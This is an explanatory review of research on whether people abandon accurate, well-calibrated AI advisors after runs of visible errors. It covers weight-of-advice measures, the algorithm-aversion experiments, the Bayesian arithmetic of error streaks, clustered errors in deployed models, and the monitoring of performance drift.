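# Whether people abandon well-calibrated AI advisors after runs of visible errors

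## The question and how reliance on advice is measured

Many people now make decisions with advice from an AI system, such as a sales forecast, a suggested diagnosis or an answer to a tax question. In research on such decisions, an *advisor* is a system or person that gives a recommendation or forecast. The *overseer* is the person who decides whether to follow the advice, change it or stop using the advisor. Even a very good advisor makes mistakes, and some of them fall close together by chance, in an *error streak*. Psychologists, forecasting researchers and computer scientists have studied whether visible mistakes lead overseers to drop advisors they would have done better to keep.

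For example, a manager might order fresh food for a chain of grocery shops using an AI system that forecasts each week whether demand will rise or fall. Over two years, about 80% of its forecasts have been correct, compared with about 65% of the manager's own. Then it is wrong three weeks in a row. The shops throw away stock in the first week and run short in the next two, and the manager has to decide whether to keep the system.

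The worry about cases like this assumes a sequence of events. The advisor errs, the overseer notices, she trusts it less, she stops using it, and its developers respond by changing it. The sequence can stop at any step. The grocery manager sees every error because the sales figures arrive a week later, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may never get *ground-truth feedback*, meaning news of the correct answer after the decision. A person can also trust a tool less but keep using it because nothing better is available. Developers might make the advisor more accurate, which would be no cause for worry, or they might make its advice look safer or more agreeable. They can do the latter unintentionally, since they train many AI systems against a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people prefer.

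### Calibration and superior accuracy

An advisor is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match how often its forecasts come true. Suppose the grocery system gives 100 forecasts a probability of 80% and another 50 a probability of 60%. It is calibrated if about 80 of the 100 and about 30 of the 50 come true. About 40 forecasts will then be wrong, as its probabilities implied, so these errors don't show that the system has broken down.

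A *superior* advisor is more accurate on average than the alternative available to the overseer. The grocery system is superior to the manager because it gets 80% of forecasts right and she gets 65%. Superiority depends on the alternative, so the system would no longer be superior if the manager could hire a forecaster who was right 85% of the time.

An advisor can be well calibrated without being more accurate than the person it advises, and vice versa. If the grocery system attached 99% confidence to every forecast and still got 80 in 100 right, it would remain better than the manager but be badly calibrated, with twenty errors where its stated confidence implied one. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a weather program that gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. But treated as a yes-or-no forecast, it would predict a dry day every time and be right on 70%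 of days, so it would be of little use to a resident who is right on 85% by looking at the sky.

Most experiments on how people react to algorithmic advice establish only that the algorithm's errors are smaller on average than a person's. The advice usually comes as a number with no probability attached. Strictly, these experiments are evidence about whether people abandon more accurate advisors. They don't test whether people would be more patient with an advisor that had given them a calibrated warning of its errors.

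### Choosing, adjusting and reporting trust

*Reliance* is how far a person's decisions follow the advice. Researchers distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. Trust is roughly the expectation that the advisor will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Studies of whether people give up on an advisor use measures of both.

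The simplest measure of reliance is a single choice of whose forecasts will count. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose whether their own estimates or a statistical model's would determine their bonuses for all ten upcoming forecasts. This resembles the grocery manager's decision to keep or drop the system. But the measure is crude, because someone who would have given the model nearly half the weight in each estimate and someone who would have ignored it can both choose their own estimates.

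Researchers get a finer measure from the *judge-advisor method*. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, then sees an advisor's estimate, then gives a final answer, often with money riding on its accuracy. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used it in a simple form. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the figure of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants, so any difference between the groups had to come from the label. The result of each trial is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

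weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu's *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (2022), a judge starts with an estimate of 150, sees advice of 163 and ends at 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 units between the first estimate and the advice, so the advice gets a weight of 5 ÷ 13, or 0.38. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it outright.

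What would be a sensible score? When the advice comes from one other person picked at random, Logg and colleagues note, the judge should in general average the two estimates, for a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30% to 35% of the way. For a superior advisor the right weight is higher. If both parties make unbiased estimates and their errors are independent, the judge minimises the expected squared error with a weight of

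(judge's error variance) ÷ (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance).

If the judge's typical error (standard deviation) is 20 pounds and the advisor's is 10, the best weight to give the advice is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8. So a judge who moves a third of the way toward the advice is underusing a more accurate advisor even before it makes a visible mistake. A low weight after a run of errors therefore proves little unless the researchers also know the weight before the run, or the weight people give a human advisor with the same record.

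The formula has no value when the first estimate equals the advice. It falls below 0 when a judge moves away from the advice and rises above 1 when a judge overshoots it; Logg and colleagues reset such scores to 0 and 1. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), divide absolute distances instead, so a judge who retreats from 150 to 145 after seeing advice of 163 scores 0.38, the same as if she had moved to 155.

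Weight of advice also needs a numerical estimate, so for yes-or-no decisions researchers often measure how frequently people agree with the advice, or how frequently they change their first answer after seeing it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person who agrees with the advice but would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on it. That is one reason 20 of the 22 experiments collected an answer before showing the advice.

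Finally, researchers can ask people how much they trust the advisor. Dietvorst and colleagues asked for confidence in the model on a scale from 1 to 5. Longer questionnaires include a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, scores on the short form respond to changes in how trustworthy a system is and predict people's intention to rely on it, which is not the same as actual reliance.

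### Why the measures disagree

People who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and use and found a low average correlation between them. They also found that, in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. If trust also falls faster than use when reliability drops, a study that measures only trust will exaggerate how readily people abandon an advisor.

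A small study from a US Army laboratory found a similar gap between trust and reliance among professionals. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, put 17 military aviators through a simulated cockpit workload in which they could hand tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The kind of task and the mental workload predicted how the aviators used the automation, but neither their general propensity to trust technology nor their trust in this system did. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, but the result fits the review. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students rated human experts as more trustworthy but turned to AI more, in large part because they found AI socially easier to approach.

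Stated preferences are also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), people forecasting world events said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but the source of the advice did not affect how much they changed their forecasts in response. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own first forecast and how confident the advisor was.

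The two behavioural measures can also give different results. In tasks where people forecast from a set of cues, such as an applicant's grades and test scores, earlier researchers had found that people prefer an algorithm's forecasts until they get feedback on outcomes, and human forecasts afterwards. In tasks where people extend a time series, researchers had reported the reverse. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the cue studies had used a choice and the time-series studies had used advice-taking. When they ran a time-series experiment with a choice, the difference between the two kinds of task disappeared. The measure used may therefore determine whether an experimenter concludes that feedback reduces or increases reliance on algorithms.

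Several things could produce such a reversal. A small loss of confidence leaves most people's choices unchanged, affecting only those who were already close to switching, whereas it can lower the weight of advice for everyone. Choosing one's own forecast over the algorithm's can also reflect either distrust of the algorithm or overconfidence in oneself, as Logg and colleagues observe, and only a comparison with a human advisor can separate the two. People are also attached to their own intuitions, and sometimes follow them while admitting that another judgment is more likely to be right.

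Group averages can also conceal differences in how individuals respond to errors. In the model of Himmelstein and Budescu, a judge on any one occasion declines the advice, adopts it or compromises. Suppose the average weight of advice in a group falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after an error streak. Everyone may have moved their estimates slightly back towards their own view, or four people in five may have changed nothing while the fifth stopped using the advice. Both changes produce the same average, but only the second would be abandonment.

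The usual methods are worst at capturing how reliance changes over time. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed score each interaction by itself, and few follow reliance as it develops. An error streak is a sequence, and a single choice at the end of an experiment cannot show whether people would have come back to the advisor a week later. Leffrang and colleagues came closer to the real situation by having participants play managers of a flood-protection organisation for ten rounds. In each round, participants made a first forecast, received advice, made a final forecast and saw the true water level, which yields ten weights of advice per person. Such repeated measurements are rare outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that logs of chatbot conversations show what users type next but mostly leave out what they believe or go on to do.

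### The older puzzle

The suspicion that people are unfair to algorithms is much older than today's AI advisors. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a prediction from the same facts about a person. An expert can weigh the facts informally (clinical prediction), or someone can apply a fixed rule to them, such as an equation (statistical or mechanical prediction). Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the rules were more accurate overall than the experts.

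Later comparisons supported him. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that the mechanical method almost always equalled or beat the clinical one. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. The mechanical method therefore usually matched or beat the experts, but in more than half of the studies an expert who declined to use it did not lose much accuracy. These comparisons, too, measured accuracy and not calibration.

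Still, many experts did not welcome such rules, even though they were cheap, consistent and at least as good. Logg and colleagues recount that clinicians in the 1950s were sceptical of the findings, and that similar anecdotes became received wisdom decades before anyone tested them. Writers on the subject guessed that experts wanted perfect forecasts, believed that people, unlike formulas, can learn from experience, or found it dehumanising to reduce a patient to an equation. Dietvorst and colleagues remark that most of this was based on anecdote.

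Later experiments introduced the terms the field now uses. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a person's judgment to that of an algorithm that is at least as accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm appreciation* is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. *Overreliance* is following advice that is wrong or worse than one's own judgment.

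That definition of overreliance contains two tests, which can give different results. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance case by case, as agreement with incorrect advice. By that measure, the grocery manager over-relied three weeks in a row. But over the two years, the system was right 80% of the time and she was right 65% of the time, so following its forecasts was the better bet in each of those weeks, unless she could have seen some sign at the time that they were bad.

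## What a run of errors tells a rational overseer

Before the grocery manager takes the three misses themselves as such a sign, she needs to know how often a sound system would miss three times in a row.

### Runs that arise by chance

Suppose the system is wrong on 20% of its forecasts and its errors are independent. The chance that three forecasts chosen in advance are all wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The manager is much more likely than that to see three misses in a row at some point, because she has been watching for two years and a run could have started in almost any week.

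The relevant figure is the chance of at least one run somewhere in a long series, and MathPages' *Bernoulli Trials* gives a short formula that builds it up one forecast at a time. If e is the error rate and P(n) is the chance that the first n forecasts contain a run of at least k errors, then

P(n) = P(n − 1) + e^k × (1 − e) × [1 − P(n − k − 1)]

The first term covers series that already contained a run by forecast n − 1. The second covers series whose first run is complete at forecast n. In those series, the last k forecasts are all wrong, the one just before them is right (otherwise the run would have been complete earlier), and the forecasts before that contain no run.

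At a 20% error rate, the chance that the first three forecasts are all wrong is 0.008, and the fourth forecast adds 0.008 × 0.8, or 0.0064, to the chance of having seen a run of three errors. The additions shrink slowly, because more and more series already contain a run. By the hundredth forecast, the chance of at least one such run is about 47%, compared with about 12% for a run of at least four. *A Combinatoric Proof and Generalization of Ferguson's Formula* (2004) gives an equivalent method, which sorts the possible series by where the first break in a run falls.

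Over 100 forecasts, a sound system has about a 47% chance of producing a run of three errors like the one the manager saw. The manager's own judgment, which is wrong 35% of the time, would have about a 95% chance of producing one. At the system's error rate, the longest run grows by about one error each time the number of forecasts increases fivefold, according to an approximation given by MathWorld.

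### Learning about a fixed error rate

In practice the manager does not know the error rate and has to estimate it from the outcomes she has seen. Suppose for now that she is sure the rate never changes. She can then revise her estimate using Bayes' rule, usually applied through the beta-binomial model. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used this model as a benchmark for people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy. The model represents a belief as a count of successes and failures, some of which may be imaginary. A belief with a successes and b failures is written Beta(a, b), and its expected accuracy is a ÷ (a + b). Each correct forecast adds one to a, and each error adds one to b.

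An overseer who has seen 100 outcomes, 80 of them correct, holds Beta(80, 20). Three more errors change this to Beta(80, 23) and lower her estimate from 80% to 80 ÷ 103, or about 78%. For an overseer who has seen only five outcomes, four of them correct, the same errors change Beta(4, 1) to Beta(4, 4) and lower her estimate from 80% to 50%. If both overseers are right 65% of the time on their own, the first should still prefer the advisor's judgment, while the second should now prefer her own. If the second had also relied on a published test of the advisor on several hundred cases much like hers, her estimate would have fallen almost as little as the first overseer's.

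In this model, the order of the outcomes is irrelevant. Three errors in a row lower the estimate exactly as much as three errors scattered over a year, so a streak has no special meaning. (Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues revised their beliefs in the right direction but at only about half the Bayesian rate.)

The model's obvious weakness is that a long record makes its estimates very slow to change. The overseer with 100 outcomes would have to see 24 consecutive errors before her estimate fell below 65%. Software can be similarly slow. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), AI agents used a different updating formula to keep running estimates of how reliable six advisor models were. When the advisors received a lot of misleading information, the estimates generally fell fast at first and more slowly later. When all the information was misleading, the advisors were almost never right,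 yet the estimates stayed at around 20%.

### When the advisor may have broken

Long before the twenty-fourth error, a sensible overseer would stop believing the error rate was constant. A supplier may have changed the data format, or a software update may have gone wrong. Suppose that before the run began, based on everything she had seen up to then, the manager thought there was a 5% chance that the system's error rate had risen from 20% to 50%.

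The calculation is easiest in odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. A broken system is 2.5 times as likely as a sound one to get a forecast wrong (0.5 ÷ 0.2), so each error multiplies the odds of a break by 2.5. Three errors multiply them by 15.6, giving odds of 0.82 to 1, or a probability of about 45%. Her expected accuracy for the next forecast is then 0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 80%, or about 66%.

| Errors in a row | Chance the system has broken | Expected accuracy of its next forecast |
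|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 79% |
| 1 | 12% | 77% |
| 2 | 25% | 73% |
| 3 | 45% | 66% |
| 4 | 67% | 60% |
| 5 | 84% | 55% |

The manager is right 65% of the time, so she should follow the system after three errors but stop after four. Under the fixed-rate model, she would have continued for another twenty errors.

The answer after three errors, however, is a close call that depends on numbers she can only guess. Three errors would have been enough to drop the system if she had started from a 7% chance of a break, but even four would not have been enough if she had started from 2%. If the worst break she feared would raise the error rate to 30%, the system would still be better than she is, so no streak could justify dropping it on those grounds. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) makes the general point that when people do not know the process that generates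 a recommendation, there is no unique Bayesian answer without further assumptions about what they take that process to be. An experimenter who programmed an advisor with a constant error rate knows that it has not broken, but the participants usually don't, so dropping it after a streak is not necessarily irrational.

Any rule for dropping an advisor trades false alarms against delay. A manager who dropped her system after any three consecutive errors would lose a sound one within 100 forecasts 47% of the time, but would catch a broken one after 14 forecasts on average. If she waited for four, she would lose a sound system only 12% of the time but would need 30 forecasts on average to catch a broken one. Engineers who monitor AI models in use face the same tradeoff. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes tests that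 aim to raise justified alarms as soon as possible while limiting the rate of false ones.

Looking only at unbroken streaks also discards useful evidence. A correct forecast multiplies the odds of a break by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, which offsets only about half the effect of an error. If the system was wrong three times, right once and wrong again, the chance of a break would be 56%, and the manager should stop following it even though it never missed four times in a row. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses a monitoring method from Podkopaev and Ramdas that also ignores streaks. The method compares a model's running average error with its error on the original data plus a tolerance, using statistical bounds that remain valid however often someone checks.

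### What stated confidence adds

So far every error has counted equally, but if the advisor attaches a probability to each forecast, the overseer can weigh errors by the confidence stated. If the advisor is calibrated and its forecasts are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%, at 60% confidence and 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, at 95% confidence. Over 100 such forecasts, the chance of missing three in a row at some point is about 99% at 60% confidence and about 1% at 95% confidence.

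A broken advisor that is wrong half the time, whatever confidence it states, has a 12.5% chance of making three errors in a row. For the forecasts at 60% confidence, that is about twice the chance for a calibrated advisor (0.125 ÷ 0.064), so an overseer who put the probability of a break at 5% should raise it only to about 9%. For the forecasts at 95% confidence, three errors are 1,000 times as likely from the broken advisor, and the overseer should raise the probability from 5% to 98%.

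An overseer who sees no probabilities has to treat each miss as an average one, which gives a ratio of 15.6 for three misses. She will then overreact to three misses that were likely by the advisor's own probabilities, and underreact to three that should almost never have happened. Participants in most experiments on algorithmic advice don't see probabilities either.

### Why real errors come in clusters

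Errors are usually not independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. A forecasting model learns patterns from past data, so when conditions change, every forecast that relies on an outdated pattern is likely to be wrong in the same way. If a rival supermarket opens across the road, the grocery system will overestimate demand that week and in the weeks that follow.

For example, suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time in ordinary conditions and 60% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Conditions are ordinary 80% of the time, and each kind lasts for many weeks. The overall error rate is still 20%, but the chance that three given forecasts in a row are all wrong is now about 4.4%, compared with 0.8% if errors were independent. After such a run, the chance that conditions are unfamiliar is 98%, and the next forecast has only a 41% chance of being right, compared with 80% under independence.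 The streak is therefore much stronger evidence about the next forecast than independence implies, but weaker evidence of permanent damage, since the system will be right 90% of the time again once ordinary conditions return.

The US Veterans Health Administration has an algorithm that estimates which of more than five million patients will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found no significant decline in its performance between its 2016 and 2018 scores. Then the pandemic changed how often veterans visited clinics and used telehealth, which are inputs to the algorithm. Among patients in the top tenth of risk scores, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The changed inputs may not be the whole cause, because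 removing them from the algorithm did not reduce the decline. Hospitalisation and death within 90 days also became less common overall, which by itself would lower that share.

Calibration can also fail after launch. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation and found that the calibration of all four drifted, often before any detectable loss in their ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The drift was associated more with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients. The study was observational and covered few systems, but it suggests that an overseer who learns that half of this week's data arrived late has a reason to raise her 5% estimate of the chance of miscalibration before she sees any errors.

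Language models' errors can also cluster because they tend to be of a few types. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) examined a small Qwen model writing code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, and found that three simple filters caught about 52% of its errors. A single filter, which blocked three commands that do not exist, caught 35%. A programmer who needed that kind of command would see one failure after another while a colleague saw hardly any. She should stop using the model for that job, but three such errors are closer to one piece of evidence about the model than to three. Company-wide averages may not reveal her problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that performance can change sharply for some inputs while the overall figure stays stable.

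Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had language models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. But *Pigeonholing* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 among other models, suggests that mistakes earlier in a conversation can still mislead models on problems where they were at first very confident. A user who has seen three errors in one conversation can easily check for this by asking again in a new one.

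Finally, AI services sometimes break. In August 2025 a fault sent some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault affected 16% of requests to that model in the worst hour, and users whose requests went to a wrong server were likely to have their follow-up requests sent there too. Some people therefore got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a different bug, in spring 2026, that made Claude Code, the company's programming tool, discard the model's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of a session. In both cases the company at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation. A user with a long streak of errors may have had better grounds for suspecting a fault than the company's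 averages suggested.

A change in conditions doesn't always justify falling back on the overseer's own judgment, because her accuracy may drop too. The manager's 65% also comes mostly from ordinary weeks. If she is right only 40% of the time after the new supermarket opens, a system that is right 41% of the time is still no worse than she is.

### Keeping a suspended advisor running

After four errors, the manager in the earlier example should stop acting on the system's forecasts, but she can leave it running in the background and compare its forecasts with the sales figures. Two correct forecasts would lower the chance of a break from 67% to about 45% and raise the expected accuracy to about 67%, slightly above her own, so she could start following the system again. A sound system would need about 20 forecasts on average to bring the chance of a break back down to 5%. If she cancels the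 contract instead, she will see no more forecasts that could correct her belief that the system is probably broken.

Organisation researchers call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, proposed it as an alternative explanation for behaviour that looks like aversion to risk or change. People who overrate an option discover their mistake because they keep using it, while those who underrate it stay away and don't find out. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, later showed that the bias remains even if people use the option less instead of avoiding it entirely, and that most learners who follow Bayes' rule will also underestimate an option's value, so good reasoning doesn't prevent the effect. If overseers permanently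 dropped every advisor that made four errors in a row, they would lose 12% of sound advisors with a 20% error rate within 100 forecasts and about 72% within 1,000.

Running the machine in the background helps an overseer judge it only if she learns the outcome whichever advice she follows. The grocery manager mostly does. A doctor who overrules a machine's recommendation to perform a biopsy may never find out whether the machine was right, and then having the recommendation on file doesn't help. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) modelled supervisors in this position in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. A summary from their employer, ESMT Berlin, titled *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, explains that the setting itself can keep a supervisor from learning whether the machine is better, so persistent overruling doesn't necessarily come from distrust of machines.

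An overseer should be more patient than the table suggests if she can learn whether the system is sound only by using it. In that case, ten more weeks of use after the fourth error would give the manager about half a correct forecast fewer, on average, than her own judgment would. But there is still a one-in-three chance that the system is sound, and a sound system would give her 13 or 14 more correct forecasts than her own judgment over the following 90 weeks. A short further trial would be worthwhile unless a single bad week could ruin her.

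Hospitals already run AI systems in the background, though usually before adopting them. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a *silent trial*, in which the model makes predictions in the live system but clinicians do not see them. A hospital could do the same with a system it had suspended. A trial takes longer when the outcome is rare or the model predicts further ahead, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that in many fields outcome data arrive late or incomplete. The veterans' algorithm predicts 90 days ahead, so if the health service suspended it, staff would wait three months for the first results, but would then have results for millions of patients at once.

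## Whether seeing errors makes people drop a better algorithm

The best-known evidence that people drop a better algorithm after seeing it err comes from five experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. Each participant chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. The model was more accurate in all five experiments, and the researchers mainly varied how much of each forecaster's performance participants saw before choosing.

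### The 2015 experiments

In Study 1, 361 people at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory played the part of MBA admissions officers. They read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of a series of real past applicants and forecast each applicant's percentile among classmates on a measure of success. The measure combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years later. Participants read that "thoughtful analysts" had built a model from the same kind of data on hundreds of past students.

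The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants and learned the true result after each. Another group made 15 forecasts themselves, with the same feedback. A third saw the model's forecast, their own and the true result side by side, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then had to choose, in advance, whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for all of the next ten applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

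Study 2 showed 206 people both forecasters and varied how they were paid. Some earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the actual result, some earned $1 for each within 20, and some were paid according to their average error. Participants avoided the model under all three rules, most of all under the lenient 20-percentile rule. That rule raised people's confidence in their own forecasts but left their confidence in the model about the same, apparently because it made the task look easy.

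In Study 3a, 410 people recruited online ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population rank and the number of major airports. They saw or made ten practice forecasts and then bet on a single forecast. A perfect forecast earned $1, and each rank of error reduced the payment by 15 cents. Study 3b repeated the experiment with 1,036 people. In Study 4, 354 laboratory participants each saw what one person in Study 1 had seen, and then bet on either the model or that person.

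The published paper shows the choices as bar charts. The counts behind two of the charts appear in *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, two sets of teaching notes that rework the original data. From *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, the shares who chose the model were:

| What participants had seen | Study 1 (MBA students) | Study 3b (airline passengers) |
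|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts only | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts only | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Seeing the model perform cut the share who bet on it from 64% to 24% in Study 1 and from 57% to 43% in Study 3b. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student forecasts and 90–97% larger on the airline forecasts. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both a person and the model make practice forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Yet in all four studies that allowed the comparison, participants who had seen both chose the model less often than those who had never seen it perform. This was true even of participants who had seen the model do better, although in Study 3a the difference could have been due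 to chance.

### What people learned from the model's errors

In Study 1, people who had seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.1 among people who had not. In Study 3b, the averages were about 3.35 and 3.7. Seeing a person make larger errors than the model significantly lowered confidence in that person only in Study 4, where the person was a stranger. The drop in confidence in the model statistically accounted for part of the shift in people's choices, but changes in confidence in the human did not.

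This loss of confidence mostly corrected an overestimate of the model. Participants in Study 1 who had not seen the model perform thought it would come within 5 percentiles of the truth about 47% of the time. Its forecasts would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, so the true figure was about 18%. The group that watched only the model guessed 28%. On the airline task, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, people who had seen it perform expected 15 or 16, and it got 6. A rational overseer who starts with such inflated expectations should also lose confidence, so if participants made a mistake, it was in choosing a worse forecaster.

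Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. They seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before they would use it.

Every group of participants thought the model more likely than the human to be exactly right, which counts against an old explanation that people drop a better algorithm because they hope for a perfect forecast and think only a human can produce one. In Study 3b, even among people who thought the model more likely to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. This 8-point gap is about half the gap in the whole sample, so hopes of perfection may still have played some part.

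Participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that were true of the task, it would be a good reason to forgive a person's errors sooner than a model's. But learning could hardly have improved their performance here, because participants in Study 1 got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts, and those on the airline task made only one.

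### What the design leaves open

The student model was more accurate than the participants, but still not very accurate. Its average error in Study 1's paid rounds was 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants. Always answering "50th percentile" would have given an error of about 25, assuming that applicants' results were spread evenly. Participants who abandoned the model gave up 40 cents on average. The airline model was off by about 4 ranks, compared with 12 or 13 for always guessing the middle. Fewer people abandoned that model after seeing it perform, but its accuracy may not be the reason. The two studies also differed in their participants, pay and number of forecasts.

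The experiments cannot show whether a run of errors does more damage than a poor average. Participants saw 10 or 15 ordinary, imperfect forecasts for randomly chosen cases. By the strict 5-percentile standard, the student model missed about four times in five, so nearly everyone who watched it must have seen several misses in a row. But nobody saw the same misses spread out, so there was no comparison group. The researchers also did not compare understandable errors with obvious ones, a difference that Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman's *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* treats as a separate influence.

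Participants also made only one binding choice, so they could not return to the model after a few bad forecasts of their own. Those who watched the model had never relied on it, so they did not abandon it in the strict sense. The evidence that its errors put them off comes from comparing groups of people who were all new to the model. The grocery manager, by contrast, has used her system for two years and would have to change an established habit. The model also gave no probabilities, so these experiments tested how people respond to a more accurate model, not a well-calibrated one.

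### Comparing the algorithm with the alternative

An overseer who sees only an algorithm's errors has to guess how large the alternative's errors would be. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports experiments in which participants chose between an AI and a human forecaster after learning how far off one of them had been before. Participants turned away from the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, whether or not it had done worse than they expected of an AI. This aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger.

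A later version of *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that participants did not abandon the AI when they learned that it and the human had made errors of the same size. This is hard to reconcile with a general intolerance of machine error, which should have led them to favor the human. The paper proposes that people update their view of which forecaster is more competent in a fairly rational way.

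That explanation fits one group in the 2015 experiments well. People in Study 1 who had watched only the model thought it would come within 5 percentiles 28% of the time and that they would do so 33% of the time. Their true figure was about 14%, but they had seen no record of their own forecasts that could have corrected their estimate. Betting on themselves was reasonable given what they believed.

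People who saw both the model's record and their own often bet on themselves, even though on average they rated the model as more accurate. In Study 1, they estimated the model's success rate at 37% and their own at 32%, yet 77% bet on themselves. In Study 3b, they expected the model to be off by 6.5 ranks and themselves by 8.3, yet 58% bet on themselves. These estimates are averages, and Dietvorst and colleagues asked for them after people had chosen, but many participants apparently thought the model was better and still declined to use it. Attachment to their own judgment could explain this, and it would be weaker in experiments where the alternative is someone else. People in Study 4, who chose between the model and a stranger, were indeed more willing to use the model than those in Study 1, although seeing it perform still made them less willing to use it.

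People can compare an algorithm's accuracy with their own case by case when a task allows it. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, had students judge mammograms or the direction of moving dots with help from an algorithm they knew was right 70% of the time. Working alone, a typical student was right about 95% of the time on the easy dot displays and about 52% on the hard ones, barely better than guessing. The best policy was therefore to ignore the algorithm on easy displays and follow it on hard ones. Across three experiments, participants relied on the algorithm selectively in this way, based on what they had learned about its accuracy and their own.

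The students in those experiments could feel that some displays were hard. When people can't tell which cases are hard, knowing an algorithm's accuracy may not be enough to keep them using it. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to judge from three grades whether a student had won honours. Participants had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and one group also read that people who tried to beat it did a lot worse. Most tried anyway and scored lower than the rule. They departed from it more when they received feedback after each case than when they received none.

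### One binding choice or many small ones

People who can choose again at each decision have less to lose by giving an algorithm another chance. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin examined 221,000 insulin-dose decisions to see how patients responded to a dosing algorithm's mistakes and to their own. The algorithm's mistakes reduced its use, but by less than the patients' own mistakes increased it, which is the opposite of what would be expected from the 2015 findings. If patients and the algorithm made mistakes equally often, use of the algorithm would therefore tend to grow.

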